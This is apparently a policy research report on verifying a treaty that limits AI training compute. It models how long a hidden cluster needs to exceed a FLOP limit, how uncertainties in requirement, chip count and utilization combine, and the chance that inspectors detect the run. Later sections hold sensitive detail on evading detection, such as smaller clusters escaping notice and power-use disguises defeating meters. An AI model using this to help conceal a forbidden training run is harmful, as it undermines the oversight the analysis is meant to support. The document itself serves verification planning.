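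### Counting downtime once

The run-time formula multiplies utilization by availability, so each lost hour has to count against exactly one of them. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training time, divides a run into effective training, initial start-up, fault recovery and checkpoint saving. A utilization figure that covers only effective training can be multiplied by availability without counting any lost hour twice.

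Many published utilization figures cover more than the time spent training. Reflection's Beam run averaged 18% of peak while training, but 13% over the whole period, which includes time when the chips were down or doing other work. A verifier who multiplied the 13% by an availability of 90% would count the downtime twice and overestimate the run time by 11%, making the detection window look longer than it is.

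Sources don't always make clear whether a utilization figure already accounts for time lost to failures. *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for cluster failures, cites an average utilization of 32% to 36% for GPT-4 and attributes it to failures and recovery measures. If that is right, the figure needs no further deduction, but it does need one if it covers only active training. Checkpoints cause the same problem. Wan and colleagues report the pauses for saving as a loss of MFU, so anyone who uses an MFU measured that way and also deducts saving time from availability would count that time twice.

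The word "utilization" adds to the confusion. *SIGMA* reports an "effective utilization" of 94% and an MFU of 21% for the same cluster. The first figure is the share of the cluster's time that went into jobs, so it is closer to a measure of availability, and the chips ran far below 94% of their peak speed.

Some faults slow a run without stopping it, and these are easy to leave out. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes an IBM job on 768 chips that suddenly became almost three times slower. An MFU averaged over the whole run would include such slowdowns, but one measured on a good day would not. Availability figures would also exclude them, because the job would still count as available.

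*SIGMA*'s users held back a few percent of the cluster to replace failed machines. A cheater with 10,000 chips who keeps 500 in reserve trains on only 9,500. The verifier can lower either the chip count or the availability figure to reflect this, but lowering both would count the reserve twice.

### Chips that never come back

An interruption delays training, but the chip can often be used again after a restart or repair. Losing a chip permanently matters more to a cheater under a treaty, because inspectors who track every new chip from the factory would prevent the cheater from replacing it.

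Good data on permanent losses is scarce. The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 of its chips, 4,220 of which failed at least once in one of two serious ways. That is 22% in nearly seven years, or 3% to 4% a year. Both kinds of failure could lead to replacement but did not always. Titan's chips were also much older designs than those AI companies use now.

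Higher estimates for modern chips rest on weak evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* derives a failure rate of 9% a year from Llama 3's training record, but it counts every interruption caused by a chip or its memory as a permanent chip failure. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect. The blogger Sean Goedecke doubts this, pointing out that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

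Steady losses lengthen a run in a simple way. If the cluster loses chips at a constant rate *a* per year, the share still working after time t is e^(−at). Over a run of length T, it does as much work as the full cluster would do in (1 − e^(−aT))/a years. Setting this equal to T₀, the run time with no losses, gives

T = −ln(1 − aT₀) / a

For short runs, this is close to T₀ × (1 + aT₀/2). If aT₀ is 1 or more, the run never finishes, because the chips fail before completing the work.

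The table applies the formula to the 32.5-day run from the earlier example and to a run that would take two years without losses. The two highest rates are a stress test. *ReviveMoE* reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and that many cases needed vendor repair. The table assumes that none of the failed hardware could be repaired.

| Permanent losses | 32.5-day run takes | 2-year run takes |
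|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 32.6 days | 2.1 years |
| 9% a year | 32.6 days | 2.2 years |
| 2% a month | 32.9 days | 2.7 years |
| 5% a month | 33.4 days | never finishes |

A verifier can ignore attrition in a run of a few weeks. Even if hardware faults occurred at Llama 3's rate and each one permanently disabled an eight-chip server, the 10,000-chip cluster would lose about a tenth of its chips by the end of the run, which would take 34 days instead of 32.5. Over years, attrition matters a great deal, especially for a cheater who has few chips and plans to compensate by training for longer.

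Hardware failures could also slow a cheater who waits. After five years of losing 9% a year, 10,000 chips would be down to about 6,200, and the 32.5-day run would take 52 days. But chips stored unused would probably last longer, and a cheater saving them for one large run would have good reason not to use them earlier.

### Operators without vendor support

Nobody has published the availability of a large cluster whose operator had no help from the manufacturer. A few public projects and one early deployment give some idea of what a team with less experience or support might face.

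*Apertus* (2025) describes a model trained with 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP on a public supercomputer in Switzerland. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. Its developers estimate that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips with overheads included, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The ratio implies an availability of about 68%, though both numbers are rounded. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service, where the developers had to resubmit the job by hand after every error.

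*SIGMA* has the most detailed record. At first, a system of about 1,600 chips had 5.5 disruptions a day, or one per 7,000 chip-hours, seven times Llama 3's rate. The largest jobs typically ran for 2.7 hours before failing. With 2.5 hours of manual recovery each time, such a job would have spent nearly half its time waiting. The cluster's effective utilization was 12% in the first month, but that probably reflects a slow start as well as failures, since 86% of its chip-hours were available. Effective utilization reached 85% in the second month and about 95% by the fourth.

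Microsoft had advantages that a cheater might lack, including a cloud division that could quickly move its jobs to healthy machines, though its repairs still depended on outside servicing. But the gains in recovery time came mainly from software that finds faults and restarts jobs, which Microsoft has published. A cheater could also practice on small, permitted runs before starting the forbidden one. Given the attrition figures, lacking a repair contract would do little harm within a month, so poor diagnosis is the greater danger to a hidden run.

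Mistakes in the training recipe can waste more training time than broken hardware. At Microsoft, a badly chosen starting point for part of a model once wasted 15 days of training, and engineers needed two weeks to find the cause. A team attempting its first large run in secret could easily lose that much time, but a verifier can't assume it will.

Availability for a hidden cluster of about 10,000 established chips could therefore plausibly range from 65% to 98%. At 40% utilization, the example run would take 45 days with 65% availability and 30 days with 98%. Availability below 65% is possible with immature chips or in the first weeks of operation, but *SIGMA*'s record suggests that a capable team could raise it above that level within a month or two.

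## How much computation a violation needs

The example of 10,000 hidden H100s assumed that the cheater needed 10^25 FLOP. A real verifier would have to choose that number based on what it is trying to prevent.

If a treaty bans training runs above a stated number of FLOP, the smallest violation is a run just above that limit, so the limit is the *rule-based* requirement. The verifier may instead worry about what the trained model could do, such as automate AI research. The *capability-based* requirement is the computation a cheater needs to train a model with that ability. Nobody knows this number precisely, and it falls as developers find better ways to train.

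The amount of computation that breaks a treaty's limit can differ greatly from the amount needed to train a dangerous model. A cheater might exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within days but need another year of training to get a model worth the risk. If training methods improve enough, a developer could build a dangerous model without exceeding the limit.

### The limits in proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which limit total training computation. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), set the limit at 10^25. Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025), and Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), set it at 10^27 but would require a license starting at 10^25.

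The table shows how long the smallest violation would take on the example cluster. None of the four proposals uses 10^26, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed it.

| Limit (FLOP) | Proposed by | Full utilization, no failures | 40% utilization, 90% availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 1.2 days | 3.3 days |
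| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 11.7 days | 32.5 days |
| 10^26 | – | 117 days | 325 days |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 3.2 years | 8.9 years |

A stricter limit leaves less time to catch the smallest violation. If the response takes 5 days, as in the earlier example, nobody could stop a run of 10^24 FLOP on this cluster before it finished, even at the slower speed. A cheater could also do that run in a month on only about 1,000 H100s, few enough for satellites to miss. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 325 days even on 100,000 hidden H100s, a cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal.

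A high limit is easier to police, but that is a poor reason to prefer it, because it also permits more dangerous training. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. They also note that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run just over their limit would therefore use less computation than these existing models did, so a verifier might accept missing it.

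Miotti and colleagues also limit a cluster's speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, so a data center that complied would need at least 3.2 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre also sets a limit, of 10^20 FLOP per second, which would make the minimum 116 days. These limits give inspectors time if the owner of a declared site starts a forbidden run, but a hidden cluster could ignore them.

Once the parties agree on a limit, the rule-based requirement is uncertain only in how computation is counted. Until then, the proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The parties may also change the limit later. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they would have to lower it if better methods made it possible to train dangerous models below it. Each tenfold cut would reduce the time needed for the smallest violation to a tenth.

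### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers usually call the decline in required computation *algorithmic progress*, although better training data contributes too. They express it as a yearly factor *r*, so an ability that takes R₀ FLOP to train now takes R₀ / r^t after t years.

The best-known estimate of how fast the computation needed for a given performance falls comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It covers pretraining, the main stage of training on existing text. Data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 suggest that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most writers round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. A recalculation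 with newer data widened that interval to between 1.5 and 64, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training FLOP and b measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained each family with the same methods at several sizes. This gave k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, ln(F) must therefore fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year, which means that F falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6. But k differed a good deal between the Llama families, and the plausible range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

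Neither estimate fully covers *post-training*, in which developers refine a pretrained model, often with reinforcement learning. A 2025 estimate cited by Epoch AI suggests that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did as well on some science and mathematics tests as conventional models trained with ten times the computation. They also cost more to run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, tried to include post-training in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI tracked the least computation that any model had needed to reach each level of ability. That minimum typically fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how MIRI averaged the levels.

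Epoch AI's own best guess is that methods across all of training become 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI's article explains that such figures look odd because the two models' designs aren't that different.

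Part of the explanation may be that some methods help large runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods. The improvements they tested, plus published estimates for others, made training less than 100 times more efficient at that scale, while the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the run. For the larger runs of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, but this is a long extrapolation, since those runs were at least ten thousand times larger than the experiments.

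This matters to a verifier because some of the measured progress may not help a cheater. Suppose transformers beat the older design by a factor of 10 in small runs and 100 in large ones. A company that moves from small runs to large ones will seem to have improved its methods tenfold compared with the older design, even if nobody has invented anything. The computation a transformer needs for a fixed ability hasn't changed. A cheater with a fixed number of chips benefits only from progress that comes from new methods and data.

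Experiments on small models suggest that this part is modest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han paired the training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. From the 2019 combination to the 2025 one, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year. They warn that their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, but also that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

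*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an even lower estimate of improvement in the training methods themselves. Excluding the transformer, it estimates less than a tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core training methods since 2018 | 1.3 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Methods and public data, small models | 1.57 |
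| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly model design, with growing runs | 2.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6 (1–50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 (2–50) |
| MIRI | Matching existing models, with post-training | 16–60 |

A verifier who takes a rate from this literature also has to avoid counting gains in utilization twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares nanochat, a recent small model, with GPT-2, which performs similarly but cost about 600 times more to train in 2019. The post roughly divides this saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. Only the methods and data reduce the FLOP requirement, together by a factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7 a year. The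 gain from fitting the software to the chips mostly belongs in the utilization figure.

The choice of rate soon affects the run time more than everything else in the formula. The next table shows how long the example cluster, at 40% utilization and 90% availability, would need to produce an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly factor | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
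| 2 | 325 days | 163 days | 81 days |
| 3 | 325 days | 108 days | 36 days |
| 10 | 325 days | 33 days | 3.3 days |
| 50 | 325 days | 6.5 days | 3 hours |

The factor of 50 is hard to believe two years in a row, but Epoch AI's range alone makes the requirement uncertain by a factor of 25 after one year. Today's requirement is also uncertain. If the proposed limits roughly indicate how much experts disagree about what is dangerous, the capability-based requirement is now between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. After a year it could be from 2 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 25,000-fold range. Both extremes are unlikely, but even a much narrower range would exceed the roughly threefold range for 16-bit utilization.

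A treaty might slow the decline. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computation, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because developers need large runs both to find some improvements and to benefit from them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that if computing power grew half as fast, so would the length of the tasks that AI can complete. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a long-term limit could lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

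Barnett therefore thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would also require restricting research. Such restrictions would be hard to verify, and harder still if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Starting from an existing model

These estimates mostly concern training from scratch. A cheater could instead start from a model that somebody else has trained, so that only the further training adds to the run time. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. At the slower speed, the example cluster would pass that limit in about 8 hours.

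A treaty can't easily take away such starting points. Barnett notes that the parameters of the top open models fill only about a terabyte and that nobody knows how to verify that an owner has deleted every copy.

A cheater could also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which engineers call *distillation*. The new model needs less computation because its training builds on what the stronger model has already learned. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. That thirtyfold reduction equals about five years of progress at a factor of 2 a year.

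Distillation mainly reduces the computation needed to catch up with existing models. According to Epoch AI, it doesn't let a developer go beyond the abilities that larger runs have already produced. A verifier should therefore ask whether a model with the feared ability already exists and whether the cheater can use it. If so, the cheater could need only a small fraction of the computation the original developer needed. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis because a distilled model's own training FLOP leaves out much of the computation behind its abilities. Anyone using their factor of 6 has to allow for distillation separately.

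Gan's model of two rival countries includes a similar effect. A country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge, and this help fades as the gap closes. The 81% figure comes from fitting the model to a scenario, not from measurement.

### The longest run worth attempting

The run-time formula sets no upper limit on how long a cheater might train, so a small cluster could in principle reach 10^27 FLOP by running for decades. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that in practice, developers would do better to start later.

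Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by date T and starts training at date S. A later start means better chips, a larger budget and better methods, which together make each day of training more productive by a factor that grows as e^(gS). The run lasts T − S, so its total value is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (T − S) = 1. Since g is the sum of the three growth rates,

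longest worthwhile run = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

Hardware growth here means growth in computation per dollar, and software growth means algorithmic progress. Growth rates are continuous and yearly, so growth by a factor of 3 a year is a rate of ln 3 = 1.10. With the figures available in 2022, the rates added up to 0.28 + 0.54 + 1.03 = 1.85, and the longest worthwhile run was 0.54 years, or 6.5 months. A developer who trained for longer would do worse than one who started later and finished on the same day.

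Epoch AI later dropped spending growth from its main calculation, because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. With factors of 1.35 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, the limit was 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2). Epoch AI also found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around 2027.

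An effective treaty would change these rates. If inspectors track every new chip, a cheater with a hidden cluster can't get more or better chips by waiting or spending more. Waiting then helps only through algorithmic progress, which restrictions on research might also slow. The first row of the table uses the recent growth factors in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), and the others assume a fixed stock of chips. The last column shows how much computation the example cluster could perform in that time at 40% utilization and 90% availability.

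| | Hardware | Spending | Algorithms | Longest worthwhile run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 months | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| No new chips | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 months | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| No new chips, slower research | 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 2.2 years | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| No new chips, very slow research | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.8 years | 4.3 × 10^26 |

If the treaty stopped new chips and slowed research, longer runs would become worth attempting. A cheater would need 325 days to do 10^26 FLOP on this cluster. On recent trends, it would do better to wait for better chips and methods. With no new chips and slower research, the same run makes sense, and the cluster could usefully do about five times as much computation as on recent trends, or nine times if research were very slow. Losing 9% of the chips a year to failures would cut the nine-times figure by about 15%. The verifier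 would have far longer to find such a run, but could no longer dismiss a small cluster as too slow to be dangerous.

The effect depends on the pause stopping the growth of computing power as well as training. In Gan's model of a pause, computing power keeps doubling every six months, a continuous rate of 1.39 a year. Even with no algorithmic progress, this growth would limit worthwhile runs to 8.7 months if the cheater couldn't add chips during the run.

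The formula describes a developer who wants to get the most from a budget by a deadline, and real developers may not behave that way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that the lengths of past runs fit all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but that the data didn't support the account of how developers choose those lengths. According to one reply to that analysis, developers do mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but runs will probably still be limited to about a year while progress stays fast.

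A cheater has other reasons to depart from the formula. Each extra month of training gives inspectors more time to find the cluster, which favors a shorter run. But a government that expects the treaty to last and has no other way to get the model might accept that risk and train for years.

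## How ranges in the inputs become a range for the window

Verifiers have at best a range for each input of the run-time formula, and inspectors need to know how those ranges affect the window. The ranges in the table are illustrative and describe a cheater who trains on H100s in 16-bit format. Each is a 90% range, meaning the planner sees a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it.

| Input | 90% range | Middle | High end ÷ low end |
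|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP requirement | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 20,000 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Utilization | 30% to 55% | 41% | 1.8 |
| Availability | 85% to 97% | 91% | 1.14 |

The middle of each range is the geometric mean of its two ends. With all four inputs at their middle values, the run takes 32.1 days, close to the 32.5 days in the earlier example. The utilization range suits a dense model, since recent mixture-of-experts runs have mostly had utilization below 30%. The tenfold range for the FLOP requirement is narrow compared with the disagreement among experts.

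### Changing one input

In the run-time formula, raising the FLOP requirement by 10% lengthens the run by 10%, and raising any of the other three inputs by 10% shortens it by 9%. One input therefore widens the range for the window more than another only when the verifier knows less about it.

Other verification estimates work the same way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. With 2.5 billion chips in the world, raising the number of chips a violation takes tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000, cuts the number inspectors must examine tenfold, from 580,000 to 58,000.

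The effect on the window is larger, because of the response time:

percentage change in window = percentage change in run time × run time / (run time − response time)

With a 5-day response, the last factor is 1.18 for the 32.5-day run and 1.75 for the 11.7-day run. If the cheater trains 10% faster than expected, the window shrinks by 11% for the first run and 16% for the second. For a 6-day run the factor is 6, and the same speedup cuts the window by more than half, from 24 hours to 11. A quicker response therefore lengthens the window and makes it less sensitive to errors in the other inputs.

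### Combining the extremes

The simplest way to combine the four ranges is to calculate the run time twice, first with every input at the end that favors the cheater and then with every input at the opposite end. A cheater who needs 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP and has 20,000 chips at 55% utilization and 97% availability finishes in 3.5 days. One who needs 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP and has 5,000 chips at 30% utilization and 85% availability takes 294 days. The two run times differ by a factor of 10 × 4 × 1.83 × 1.14, or about 84. Subtracting 5 days for the response leaves anything from no window at all to one of more than nine months, a range too wide to be much help in scheduling inspections.

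The extremes also rarely coincide. Each input has a 5% chance of being more favorable to the cheater than the end of its range. If the inputs are independent and have the bell-shaped uncertainty described below, the chance of a run shorter than 3.5 days is only about 0.4%, or 1 in 240. A planner who uses 3.5 days to prepare for a 1-in-20 case is therefore preparing for a much rarer one.

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes this effect, which it also calls "creeping safety", in risk assessments that multiply several cautious estimates. The size of the effect depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen for each. If the four inputs here were equally uncertain, combining their extreme values would give a 1-in-2,000 case. The actual combination is less extreme because one input, the FLOP requirement, accounts for most of the uncertainty.

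### Combining the distributions

A better method treats each range as a probability distribution, usually a *lognormal* one for quantities like these. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution suits estimates that are uncertain by a factor, such as two, rather than by a fixed amount, such as plus or minus 500.

Taking logarithms turns the run-time formula into a sum:

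ln(run time) = ln(FLOP requirement) − ln(chips) − ln(peak throughput) − ln(utilization) − ln(availability)

When independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances add up. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread.) Let *w* be the width of a 90% range on the logarithmic scale, ln(high end / low end). For a bell curve, w is always 3.29 standard deviations, so the widths combine like this:

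w = √(2.30² + 1.39² + 0.61² + 0.13²) = 2.76

The four numbers are the widths for the FLOP requirement, chips, utilization and availability. Peak throughput adds nothing because the chip's specification fixes it. Since e^2.76 is about 16, the 90% range for the run time is 16-fold, from 8 to 128 days. This is about a fifth as wide as the range from the extremes. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, uses the same square-root rule to combine relative errors. It applies the rule directly to percentages, which is accurate only for small errors, so a tenfold range requires logarithms.

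If the response takes 5 days, the window ranges from 3 to 123 days, a ratio of about 40. The ratio increases mainly because the response uses up 5 of the 8 days at the short end.

Squaring each width and dividing by the sum of the squares gives each input's share of the variance. The FLOP requirement accounts for 70%, the chip count for 25%, utilization for 5% and availability for 0.2%. If the verifier learned the cheater's exact utilization, the range for the run time would narrow only from 15.8-fold to 14.7-fold. Learning the exact FLOP requirement instead would narrow it to 4.6-fold.

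These shares depend on the range chosen for each input, and widening one range can change the ranking. The scenario *AI 2040* estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before a deal, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about the scenario. That 14-fold range covers only 80% of the probability. If the chip count in the example were that uncertain, it would account for 67% of the variance, the FLOP requirement for 31% and utilization for 2%.

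### A fixed requirement and a counted cluster

Utilization looks unimportant in these results only because the two largest inputs are so uncertain. A verifier can sometimes determine both, because a treaty's limit sets a rule-based requirement and inspectors can count the chips at a declared site.

With 10^25 FLOP and 10,000 chips, the middle estimate is 31.7 days and only two widths remain:

w = √(0.61² + 0.13²) = 0.62

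The 90% range is now 23 to 43 days, a factor of about 1.4 above or below the central estimate. Utilization accounts for 95% of the variance, and the window is 18 to 38 days. If the verifier also allows for mixture-of-experts models and uses a utilization range of 18% to 56%, the factor grows to 1.8.

A hidden cluster is an intermediate case, because a rule can fix the requirement but nobody has counted the chips. The run time then has a 4.6-fold range, and the chip count accounts for 83% of the variance and utilization for 16%. So the choice between best-case and realized utilization matters most when the verifier is watching known sites for breaches of a numerical limit, and least when the verifier is estimating how long an unknown cluster would need to produce a dangerous model.

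### Simulation by random draws

The square-root rule requires inputs that are independent and lognormal, and real inputs often aren't. Availability can't exceed 100%, for example, but a lognormal distribution fitted to 85% to 97% gives a higher value about once in 120 draws. The rule also doesn't fit the response time, because the formula subtracts it instead of multiplying by it.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* can handle such cases. A computer draws a value for each input from the distribution the planner thinks is right, calculates the run time and subtracts a randomly drawn response time. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and sorts the resulting windows from shortest to longest. The 500th is the 5th percentile, and the share of draws in which the response takes longer than the run is the chance that there is no window. In the example with four uncertain inputs, that chance is 1.3% if the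 response always takes 5 days and 12% if it always takes 12 days. If those two response times were equally likely, a simulation would show no window in about 7% of draws.

Simulation also lets a planner link inputs that move together. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used it to estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100.) Part of the model divided 2025 into three periods. If the periods had been independent, high draws in one would often have cancelled low draws in another, and the range for the year's total would have been too narrow. Epoch AI therefore applied the same random shock to all three.

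A correlation between two inputs can widen or narrow the range of run times. The run-time formula divides the FLOP requirement by the chip count, so their effects partly cancel if both tend to be high together and reinforce each other if one tends to be high when the other is low. The table shows the effect of a moderate correlation, 0.5 or −0.5, between the logarithms of two inputs.

| Link | Correlation | 90% range of run time |
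|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8–128 days (16-fold) |
| Cheaters who need more computation hide more chips | FLOP requirement and chips, +0.5 | 11–92 days (8-fold) |
| States with more hidden chips also have better training methods | FLOP requirement and chips, −0.5 | 6–166 days (27-fold) |
| Mixture-of-experts models lower both utilization and the computation needed | FLOP requirement and utilization, +0.5 | 9–112 days (12-fold) |
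| Skilled teams get higher utilization and need less computation | FLOP requirement and utilization, −0.5 | 7–144 days (20-fold) |

All four links are plausible, and two pairs of them have opposite effects. There is no data on secret training runs to show which is stronger. Multiplying the extremes assumes the worst possible links, in which a cheater who is lucky in one respect is always equally lucky in the others.

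The planner can therefore err in either direction. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) reports that many people consider worst-case analysis fundamentally flawed because it tends to be far too cautious. But it also warns that Monte Carlo results can be too optimistic if the analyst knows nothing about correlations. A sensible check for a verifier is to run the simulation with the most worrying correlations that seem realistic. Using the third row here would reduce the 5th percentile of the run time from 8 days to 6, and the window from 3 days to about 1.

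### Why number format isn't a smooth range

Number format is better treated as a factor of either 1 or 2 than as a range between them. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, and developers do most of the arithmetic in one format or the other.

The declared cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 23 to 43 days in 16-bit format. It would need 12 to 22 days if switching to 8-bit doubled its speed. Treating the speedup as a continuous range from 1 to 2 would give a middle estimate of 22.4 days, which is in the gap between the two ranges and so unlikely in either format. It would also make the short end too long, with a 5th percentile of 14 days instead of the 12.5 days that result if the two formats are equally likely.

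In practice the gain is smaller. On GB200s, DeepSeek-V3 trained only 22% faster in 8-bit format, and a gain of that size would make the range 19 to 35 days. The planner should therefore calculate the run time for each format, using throughput measured in that format, before deciding how much weight to give each result.

### From the window to the chance of detection

The length of a window doesn't by itself tell a government how likely it is to catch the cheater. The simplest model assumes that the verifier has the same small chance of discovering the run on each day. The chance of discovering it in time is then

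P = 1 − e^(−window / mean discovery time)

The mean discovery time is how long the verifier would take, on average, to find a run that never ended. If this time is 60 days, the verifier has an 11% chance of catching the fast cheater from the earlier example, whose window is 6.7 days, and a 37% chance of catching the slow one, whose window is 27.5 days.

Neither is close to what nuclear inspectors aim for. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. To reach 90%, the verifier would need a mean discovery time of 12 days for the slow cheater and 2.9 days for the fast one.

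The throughput assumption matters most when the verifier is neither very slow nor very fast. With a mean discovery time of a year, the verifier would catch 2% of fast cheaters and 7% of slow ones, so it will probably miss either kind. With a mean of 3 days, it would catch 89% and nearly 100%. The difference is largest at about 15 days, when it would catch 36% and 84%.

The ranges in the inputs also produce a range for the chance of detection. With a 60-day mean discovery time and all four inputs uncertain, the 90% range is 5% to 87%. With the requirement and chip count fixed, it is 26% to 47%. A planner who wants a single number should average the detection probabilities, not the windows. With all four inputs uncertain, the average probability is about 40%. Putting the average window of 41 days into the formula gives 49%, which is too high because very long windows raise the average window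 much more than they raise the chance of detection, which can't exceed 100%.

A constant discovery rate is a crude assumption that fits tip-offs and surprise inspections fairly well, but not a fixed schedule that a cheater can work around. It also leaves out the cluster's size. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a data center with about 10,000 H100s needs a large water-cooled chiller plant, which looks out of place on such a small building, while one with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that cheaters face a trade-off between a long run, which gives the verifier more time, and a fast one, which needs more hardware and is more visible.

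Suppose the daily chance of discovery is proportional to the number of chips, with a mean discovery time of 60 days for 10,000 chips. The table compares this assumption with a constant discovery rate for a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization and 90% availability.

| Chips | Run time | Chance of detection, constant rate | Chance of detection, rate proportional to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 65 days | 63% | 39% |
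| 10,000 | 32.5 days | 37% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 16.3 days | 17% | 31% |

A cluster twice as large finishes in half the time but is twice as easy to find on any given day, so these effects nearly cancel, and only the response time still favors the larger cluster. If visibility drops sharply for clusters of fewer than 10,000 chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, the cheater with 5,000 chips would be harder to catch than it appears in either column.

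Some runs are also much harder to detect than others, and a longer wait may not reveal them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter at a monitored site whose operator was disguising training as ordinary use. Against the best disguise, the meter detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. If every undetected run had kept the same 44% chance of detection each hour, 97% would have been detected within six hours. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection however long the meter ran.

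That disguise also lengthens the run, because in small experiments it took 93% more computation to train an equally good model. If the same were true of a large run, the slow cheater would need 63 days instead of 32.5, and the window would more than double. A planner who assumes both the best disguise and the lowest FLOP requirement is therefore assuming a combination that no cheater could achieve.

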